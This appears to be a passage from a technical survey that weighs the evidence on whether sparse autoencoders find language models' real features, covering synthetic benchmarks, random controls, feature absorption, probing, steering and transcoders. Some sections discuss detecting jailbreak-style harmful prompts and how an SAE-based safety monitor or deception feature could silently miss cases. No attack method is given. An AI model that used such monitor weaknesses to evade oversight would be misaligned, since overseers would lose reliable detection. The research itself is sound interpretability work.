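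None of these theorems can show whether its assumptions hold for a real model. Researchers would need the true features to check how many are on at once or how often two occur together, but those features are what the SAE is supposed to find. Estimating these numbers from the SAE's features would be circular, as it was when Bereska and colleagues used SAE features to measure superposition.

Researchers can test some of the conditions, such as whether two training runs agree and whether the directions in an SAE's list come close to cancelling one another. But these are properties of the SAE, and they don't establish that it has found the model's features. Two SAEs could agree because both found those features or because both made the same mistake, such as cutting a circle into the same 24 pieces.

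The evidence for curves shows that single directions describe some concepts poorly in at least one language model. Bhalla and colleagues chose their nine concepts because most of them vary continuously, so their results can't show how common such concepts are.

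## Tests of sparse autoencoders against known answers and random controls

Nobody knows which features a language model uses, so researchers mostly judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and how easily people or language models can label its features. Researchers can test in two ways whether good scores on these measures show that an SAE has found the model's features. They can build artificial activations from known features and check whether the SAE recovers them. They can also run the same evaluations on an SAE that had little or no chance to learn the model's features and check whether it scores lower.

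### Artificial activations with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against both known answers and random controls. For the known-answer test, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. They then looked for each true feature's closest match among the SAE's features, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

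The experiments used four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps exactly 20 features per activation, and BatchTopK keeps 20 on average. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains several nested lists of features at once. Every feature was equally common in the simple version of the data. In the realistic version, a few features appeared in up to 6 percent of activations and the rarest in about three per million.

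| Design | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The explained variance did not reveal these failures. It was about 0.67 for the three designs that found almost nothing in the simple version, and about 0.71 for all four in the realistic one. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, so many combinations of 20 directions exist that one of them comes fairly close to almost any activation, even if the directions are wrong.

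In the realistic version, the SAEs found the most common features and missed the rest. The most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of the times any feature is active, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. Low recovery is therefore less of a problem for describing typical text, but a serious one for finding rare features.

Features may also interfere with each other more in this test than in a real model. By the rough calculation used earlier, the other active features add a random error of about 0.44 to each reading in this test, compared with 0.26 in Gemma-2-2B. TopK's success in the simple version shows that recovery was possible, and Korznikov and colleagues credit its strict limit on active features. But when they tested TopK on real activations, it had no such advantage over random controls.

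In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, in which "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably have fewer features than the models they describe. The main score, F1, combines precision (how often an SAE feature is right when it switches on) with recall (how often it switches on when it should). The best SAE design, Matryoshka, scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels scored 0.974, so the data contained enough information for a higher score than the SAEs achieved.

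Every feature in this test is a straight direction, as SAEs assume, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs would have trouble even if language models contained no curved features. They also found that Matching Pursuit, which repeatedly picks the feature that fits what remains of the activation and subtracts it, rebuilt activations best but had poor features. When they squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, it explained more of the variance but its features got worse, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the fit.

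The ranking of the designs is still uncertain. When Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four SAEs on this benchmark, Matryoshka recovered features worst and TopK best. The two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery.

### Random controls on a real model

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of SAE that had random parts:

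- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions are random and never change. The encoder, which decides when each feature switches on, trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but their cosine similarity with the starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change. Only the thresholds and the directions train.

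Besides explained variance, the study used three tests. In the interpretability test, one language model labels a feature and another uses the label to predict which passages switch the feature on. In the probing test, a simple classifier tries to recognize a concept, such as a profession or a language, from a single SAE feature. The editing test transfers some feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

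The soft-frozen SAEs scored about 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The table gives the other scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
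| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that random baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baseline scores come from whichever baseline did best on each task, and no single one did that well on every task. In statistical tests across two models, two designs and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

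The controls that came closest to ordinary SAEs were also not very random in the parts being tested. Probing uses only the encoder's output, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn what the test measures. The fair control for probing is the frozen encoder, which scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. In the soft-frozen decoder, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the random start to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a true feature, the editing score fell slightly, to 0.68. With completely fixed directions, it fell to 0.55.

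So trained SAEs do learn something that these controls lack, but the scores overstate how much. A random encoder reaches 0.64 because at least one of its 73,728 random detectors will weakly track almost any concept by chance. Another result suggests that training often changes the directions less than expected. After 5 percent of training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, even though most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starting points.

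### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs normally, but on randomized language models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The randomized models can't predict text, yet in many settings, especially with the larger models, their SAE features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from the trained models.

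A further control kept the trained weights but replaced each input token with fresh random numbers every time it occurred. Interpretability then fell nearly to chance. This suggests that the random networks did so well because their inputs were consistent. The word "dog" enters a random network as the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers keep enough of that pattern for an SAE to find an accurately labeled "dog" feature, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

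Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they checked whether each feature responded to a single token or to many. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if the model is building up more abstract concepts. In random models, features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that SAEs have found what a trained model learned, not that SAEs miss it.

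### Whether the SAEs or the tests are at fault

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports this criticism. Chanin examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection, partly by building a perfect SAE for the artificial data, with the right directions and strengths. One test, spurious correlation removal, deletes features linked to a bias, such as the assumption that doctors are male, and measures how much of the bias disappears from a classifier. It ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At some settings, this test and a related one gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained. Chanin recommends against using either test.

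Probing was a more reliable test, since SAEs with better features usually scored higher on it. But it is noisy and does not separate good SAEs from one another well. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the one-feature version must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The 0.03 gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is smaller, so it is weak evidence either way. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test in the audit. Chanin could not check interpretability or editing against known answers, because artificial features have no meaning to label and no language model to edit.

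Both the SAEs and the tests have flaws. The random controls show that the tests are flawed, because it is easy to get good scores without good features. The experiments on artificial data compare the SAE's directions directly with the true ones, so bad tests can't explain why most designs failed there.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the reconstruction error into two parts:

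$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r(x).$$

Here $B$ is the matrix that gives the best linear prediction of the error from the activation $x$ (plus a constant), and $r(x)$ is the part of the error left over. In SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the predictable part made up about half of the error vector, with a range of 15 to 72 percent. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear formula explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variation.

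Missing features would produce predictable error. If an SAE has no feature for Portuguese, for example, its reconstructions of Portuguese text all lack the Portuguese direction, and a linear formula can predict the missing part from the original activation. Larger SAEs had less of this error, presumably because they had learned more features. But in the middle layers, the unpredictable error stayed about the same as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active features was fixed. If that trend continues, enlarging the SAE will never be enough to remove this error.

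It is unclear what the unpredictable part consists of. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on it, they got worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than from the predictable part, so it probably contains fewer undiscovered features. A slower, more careful way of choosing which features to switch on reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, and adding information from SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more. Later work suggests caution, because the curves that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama could leave errors that no small set of directions removes, and the Matching Pursuit result shows that a smaller error doesn't have to mean better features.

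When Engels and colleagues replaced the real activations with reconstructions, both parts of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size. The usual way of reporting this damage makes it look small, as in Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-4. For example, if a model's loss is 2.5 normally, 2.7 with the reconstruction and 12.5 with the activation set to zero, the reconstruction avoids 98 percent of the damage caused by zeroing, but the typical probability of the correct next token still falls by 18 percent.

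Even on this substitution measure, soft-frozen SAEs did about as well as fully trained SAEs of the older ReLU design, so a good score doesn't require learned directions.

### Absorption, splitting and merging

Some failures are easier to see in individual features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It switched on for most such words but not for "short", which instead switched on a feature for that word in its various spellings.

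This happens because the SAE gets a lower loss by leaving the general feature off. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions $a$ and $b$ at right angles, each of length 1, and the word "short" produces the activation $a + b$. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction uses two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. An SAE that stores the combined direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ for "short" reconstructs the activation just as well with one feature at strength 1.41, so it is sparser in both the number of active features and their total strength. The general feature then stays off wherever a more specific feature represents its direction instead, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption.

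The researchers confirmed the cause of absorption in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another. In Gemma, deleting the "short" feature made the model much worse at identifying the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, deleting the feature had little effect, showing that the first-letter information had moved into the feature for the word.

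They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other groups. It was more common in SAEs with more features and fewer of them active at once, so the usual ways of making an SAE's features more specific also make absorption worse. Absorption can therefore give false reassurance. If a feature for deceptive statements were off, the statement might be honest, or a narrower feature might have absorbed that kind of deception. People who label a feature from the passages that activate it most would not see the passages where it should be active but isn't.

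Splitting is a milder problem. One SAE had separate features for words starting with capital L and lowercase l, but no single feature for both. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. The narrower features are accurate, but if the model itself uses the general category, the SAE's description leaves out that category and makes one cause look like several.

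An SAE can also merge concepts. If red shapes in the data are often triangles, it can represent a red triangle with one active feature, "red triangle", instead of two, "red" and "triangle". If the two concepts always occur together, the data contain only their sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can then reliably separate them, and that doing so requires further assumptions. On the artificial benchmark, strengthening the correlations between features raised explained variance but slightly lowered F1, so an SAE that merges concepts can seem better when judged by explained variance alone.

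### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE found the model's own features, retraining it from a different random start should produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 percent of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, and 42 percent for the much smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,000 features per SAE.

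Comparing more runs raised the share of matched features only a little. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these were still interpretable. For example, one clearly labelled feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its closest match in another SAE responded to something unrelated. Features found in more runs had better labels on average, but any single SAE probably misses many features that people would consider meaningful.

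Longer feature lists and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs, the older design, overlapped more between runs than TopK SAEs did, but TopK did best on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so stability is a poor substitute for a known answer. Directions move little early in training, which may partly explain the differences between runs, since SAEs that start from different random directions and stay fairly close to them will end up with different lists.

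*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These features also cluster in small regions of the activation space that reappear from run to run. The SAEs may thus agree on the region and divide it up differently, as they can with a circle. This would support the claim that SAEs find real structure, but not the label on any one feature in such a region.

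### What has been tried

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known remedy for absorption. They rebuild each activation several times, first with a short list of features and then with longer lists that contain it, and add up the errors:

$$L = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features. If "starts with S" is on the short list and "short" is not, leaving the general feature off for the word "short" now makes the short list's reconstruction worse. Martin-Linares and Ling report that this substantially reduced absorption, splitting and merging on SAEBench, although redundant features remained. It also gave the best F1 on the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, at the price of a worse reconstruction. On the data of Korznikov and colleagues, it recovered no more features than BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

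Martin-Linares and Ling tried to make the features more consistent as well. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, kept the features that mattered most to the model's predictions, and started again with the encoder weights of those features fixed. After seven rounds, they had a core of 197 features, out of about 65,000, that survived the last two selections. SAEs built around this core did better on several SAEBench tests. But some of the consistency is built in, because each round copies encoder weights from the one before, so the experiment doesn't show that an independent run would find the same 197 features.

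More training data makes SAE features more reproducible but doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the large run rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the large run with 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have stabilized. The SAEs trained on smaller samples often did better on absorption. SAEs trained on activations chosen for variety scored higher on interpretability than those trained on random samples in 79 percent of comparisons, but they preserved the model's predictions less well.

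## Tests of sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the features a model uses, those features should help a researcher detect a concept, steer the model's output towards it or discover something unexpected, and do so better than simpler methods. Practical tests check this by comparing SAEs with strong alternatives on tasks people want done. They also avoid a weakness of reconstruction and labelling scores, which are nearly as high for SAEs with random parts as for trained ones.

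### The linear probe

For detection, the main rival is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations from texts that contain a concept and texts that don't, then fits one weight for each number in the activation:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. An ordinary probe on Gemma-2-2B has 2,305 numbers to fit, compared with about 340 million for the SAE described earlier. An SAE probe uses the same formula but replaces $x$ with the strengths of a few SAE features, usually those that differ most between the two groups of texts. An ordinary probe has enough weights to fit accidental patterns in a small training set. A probe that uses 16 meaningful features should be less likely to do this.

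Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-9B. They asked whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods would improve results. For each task, they used the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. When training data were plentiful and clean, they ended up using an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the five ordinary methods alone.

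They then made detection harder in four ways:

| Difficulty | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped at random | No average gain over an ordinary probe |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks with translated, altered or harder test inputs | Worse than an ordinary probe overall |

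An SAE probe can fail when its inputs change. For example, one feature responded to mentions of living rooms and had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On French translations, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64 because it was not active on the French phrase. Its label was right for English, but someone relying on the label would have expected the feature to work in French too.

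Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6 percent of datasets, up from 2.2 percent when the SAE probes used only the last token. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

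Better SAE designs have not clearly helped either. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a small upward trend in probing scores that could have been due to chance. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

### Detecting harmful intent

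Google DeepMind's interpretability team had released Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that many of these studies use, so it had reason to hope SAEs would be useful. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the team's results on detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained new jailbreaks, wordings meant to make a model comply with a harmful request. Others looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

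An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.999 even on the new kinds of prompt. No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts well. Probes with about 20 features separated them well and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds. The team had expected the reverse. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

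Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Its AUC was lower than that of a probe on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore left out information about harmful intent, and this loss mattered mainly on the unfamiliar prompts.

The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and explore other directions. It said these results would not have justified the decision by themselves, but other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team still expected SAEs to be helpful for investigating mysterious behaviour, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

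### AxBench

Steering means changing a model's activations so that a chosen concept appears in its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this for 500 concepts at each of four model layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, so a method gets no credit for inserting the concept into incoherent text.

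The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUCs.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
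| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means finds a direction for a concept by subtracting the average activation of texts without it from the average of texts with it. Even this simple method beat the SAEs at both tasks. Prompting, which asks the model to include the concept, steered best by far.

When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so many of the original labels must have been poor. They acknowledge that the SAEs' bad results partly reflect the automatic labelling, which tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. But steering did not improve at all. The gap between detection and steering was even wider for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs.

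### Two replies to AxBench

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the benchmark used the wrong features. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly influence the output, and few do both. One feature in Gemma responded to the word "primary". Strengthening it a little changed nothing, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school", as if it were completing "primary school". A feature in a later layer made words for hair more likely, and strengthening it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

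To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction should promote. They then strengthen the feature while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure whether one of those tokens becomes more likely. The test requires only one run of the model per feature.

With the strictest filter, SAE steering on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140, so the paper describes a two- to threefold improvement. However, the paper's own unfiltered SAEs already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the scores by 86 and 21 percent. The rest of the improvement came from other differences between the two studies. Filtering also removes features that steer badly rather than improving them. In a broader sample, a mild threshold removed about 60 percent of features. A user who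 wanted to steer towards a concept represented by one of those features would still have no good way to do so with the SAE.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums that the writers had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, discarded rare tags and features with little effect on the output, and kept the best 50 feature-tag pairs. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

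The result shows that an SAE contains some accurately labelled features that work for steering. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE was tested on new and apparently simpler ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each feature. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for every concept in AxBench, so this difference can't explain the improvement.

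AxBench starts with a list of concepts and tests how well an SAE can produce them, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the SAE and search it for features with good labels. Someone who wants to control a model usually has a concept in mind already, so AxBench is closer to that use.

### Why steering vectors decompose badly in an SAE

Difference in means often steers better than a single SAE feature, so a researcher might use an SAE to decompose the resulting steering vector. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that this can mislead. It cites an experiment on GPT-2 XL in which some of the features found seemed irrelevant to the behaviour, and removing them sometimes improved the steering.

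An SAE can lose part of a steering vector because it allows only positive feature strengths. Suppose cheerful texts have an average strength of 3 on a "happy" feature and 1 on a "sad" feature, while gloomy texts have 1 and 3. The steering vector is the difference, which is +2 on "happy" and −2 on "sad". The SAE reports "happy" at 2 and leaves out "sad". If the two directions are at right angles, this omits half of the vector's squared length.

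The other problem is that the standard encoder subtracts a constant offset, the large part that ordinary activations have in common, before it computes features. A steering vector made by subtracting one average from another doesn't contain this common part, because it has already cancelled. If the common part has a length of 10 and the steering vector a length of 2.8, what remains after the encoder's subtraction is mostly the common part with its sign reversed, and the resulting features may have little to do with the steering vector. A researcher can avoid both problems by running the SAE on the cheerful and gloomy texts separately and comparing the feature strengths.

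### When a feature is active and what it does

The encoder determines when an SAE feature is active, and the decoder determines what the feature adds to the activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues that researchers should interpret both, since most earlier work identified a feature with its decoder direction alone. Labels usually come from the texts on which a feature is active, so they describe the encoder's role.

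Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observing a feature's activity can't in general determine what changing it would do. Suppose a model holds two copies of the same number and its output depends only on the second. The copies always match in ordinary text, so the first predicts the output perfectly even though changing it has no effect. Observing the model on more text would not reveal which copy the output depends on.

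Someone with access to the weights can estimate the effect from gradients instead. If $\Delta$ is the planned change to the activation $H$ and $F$ is the output of interest, the estimated effect is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big].$$

The gradient here is taken with respect to the activation, not the weights. Guo and colleagues tested the gradient estimate on four language models by deleting single features. Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a linear probe. The probe scored below half partly because it used only the last token. Many features were active only on earlier tokens, so the probe predicted no change for them, which counted as wrong. When the team raised features to five times their highest observed strength, the gradient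 estimate was badly off for most of them.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.24 between how often a feature is active and its causal importance across 20 SAEs. Features that were active more often tended to matter more in TopK SAEs but less in the three other designs.

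Even when an SAE direction matches a true feature, researchers need to test how changing it affects the model's output. In a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), one SAE direction counted as a match although it pointed opposite to the true feature. Strengthening it had no measured effect because it pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU cut it off.

Features that seem separate can also have overlapping effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features responded to only one of these concepts, though each concept was typically spread over about ten features. Yet steering the best feature for one concept often affected other concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, one older SAE design had an average selectivity of about 0.25, which corresponds to total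 side effects on unrelated concepts about four times as large as the intended effect. TopK SAEs were more selective. The researchers measured these effects with a probe on the final layer, so the effects on the text the model writes may be larger or smaller.

When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Features can therefore each affect several concepts even when they don't interfere with each other. For concepts known in advance, Mueller and colleagues recommend methods that learn from labelled examples.

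### Task performance and faithfulness

An SAE may describe the model correctly even if it performs worse than a linear probe. Smith and colleagues point out that Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, only many related ones that a probe can combine. In that case, even a perfect SAE would have no single feature for harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise say that knowing the model's true features might give only a slight advantage in probing. The information missing from SAE reconstructions is more direct evidence of a fault, because the same kind of probe did worse on the reconstructions than on the original activations.

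Good task performance doesn't prove that the features are right either. In Chanin's tests on artificial data, probes that could use 16 SAE features detected single concepts with more than 99 percent accuracy for almost every trained SAE, but the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. Probing results are also noisy. When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three random seeds each, a different design scored highest on single-feature probing for each seed.

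Steering tests even less of the SAE than it seems to. Jørgensen and Hansen set one feature's strength $z_f$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode the result and add back the part of the activation that the SAE had missed. All the other features cancel, and the new activation is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\, d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's direction. The experiment therefore tests one direction and its label, and would come out the same if every other direction in the SAE were wrong, provided $z_f$ stayed the same. It also can't show that the model uses the direction in ordinary text, especially when $\alpha$ is far above normal. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call steering "controlled damage", and see its value mainly as a check on labels.

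### Editing image generators

Image generators may suit SAEs better than language models do in one respect. Prompting is the hardest method to beat in language models, but a developer who wants an image generator never to draw something can't rely on prompts, because the user writes them. With an SAE, the developer can instead find the features for the unwanted concept and set their strengths to zero while the model removes noise from the picture. Smith and colleagues count this kind of unlearning in diffusion models among the "signs of life" for SAEs.

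Reliably removing a concept is harder than adding features to change a picture, which Shabalin and colleagues did with Flux 1. The concept has to disappear at every denoising step and for every wording of the prompt, while other concepts stay intact. Mueller and colleagues' results for text are a reason to check for side effects, and AxBench is a reason to compare the SAE with fine-tuning and with simple directions, such as a difference in means.

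### Finding what nobody was looking for

A linear probe needs labeled examples of a concept, so a researcher has to think of the concept first. An SAE learns its features without labels, and its defenders argue that it is therefore better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting or steering known ones.

Early in the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without recognizing harm. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. These fixes also helped the linear probe, so the published scores understate what the SAE contributed.

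Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in published datasets. In a collection of human and AI-written texts, a leading feature responded mostly to full stops, which revealed that the AI texts were more likely to end with one. In a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar was active on many sentences labelled grammatical. Three language models then rechecked 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the original label for about a quarter of them. On those disputed sentences, the single feature was much more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels.

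But ordinary probes could also reveal both faults. A probe flagged the mislabelled sentences. For the AI-written texts, the team ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. These results weaken the argument that finding such faults requires an SAE, although the team already knew about the faults when it tried the simpler method.

SAEs still have some advantages over probes. An SAE can list separately the patterns that a probe may combine into one direction. Many SAE features already have labels on public websites, so looking them up takes little work. Researchers who want to understand a dataset can use an SAE from a model other than the one under study. Smith and colleagues also describe SAEs as promising for generating hypotheses about labelled texts and for auditing models.

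An SAE's errors also do less harm in discovery, because researchers can check what it suggests. A researcher who suspects that only the harmless prompts contain questions can count the question marks, so a misleading feature wastes only a little time. A safety monitor built on the same feature could miss a dangerous prompt without anyone noticing. However, failing to find a feature for deception is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept, because of absorption and the differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds.

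## Case studies that follow a computation across layers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes one layer of a model. When a language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", an SAE halfway through the model might list features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but the list doesn't show whether later layers use the first letters of those words. Deleting a feature shows whether it affects the answer, but not how the layers in between use it.

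### Transcoders

Features are hard to follow from one layer to the next mainly because the neurons in each layer's MLP combine them nonlinearly. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. If $a$ is 1, the neuron outputs 1 when $b$ is 1 and 0 when $b$ is 0, so the contribution of $a$ depends on $b$ and can't be described by a single number. A layer has thousands of neurons, and each mixes many features.

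A transcoder avoids the neurons by imitating the whole MLP. Unlike an SAE, which rebuilds its own input, it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output from a few features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version whose features can each write to several layers. They trained these cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. At layer $\ell$, the feature strengths $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

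$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

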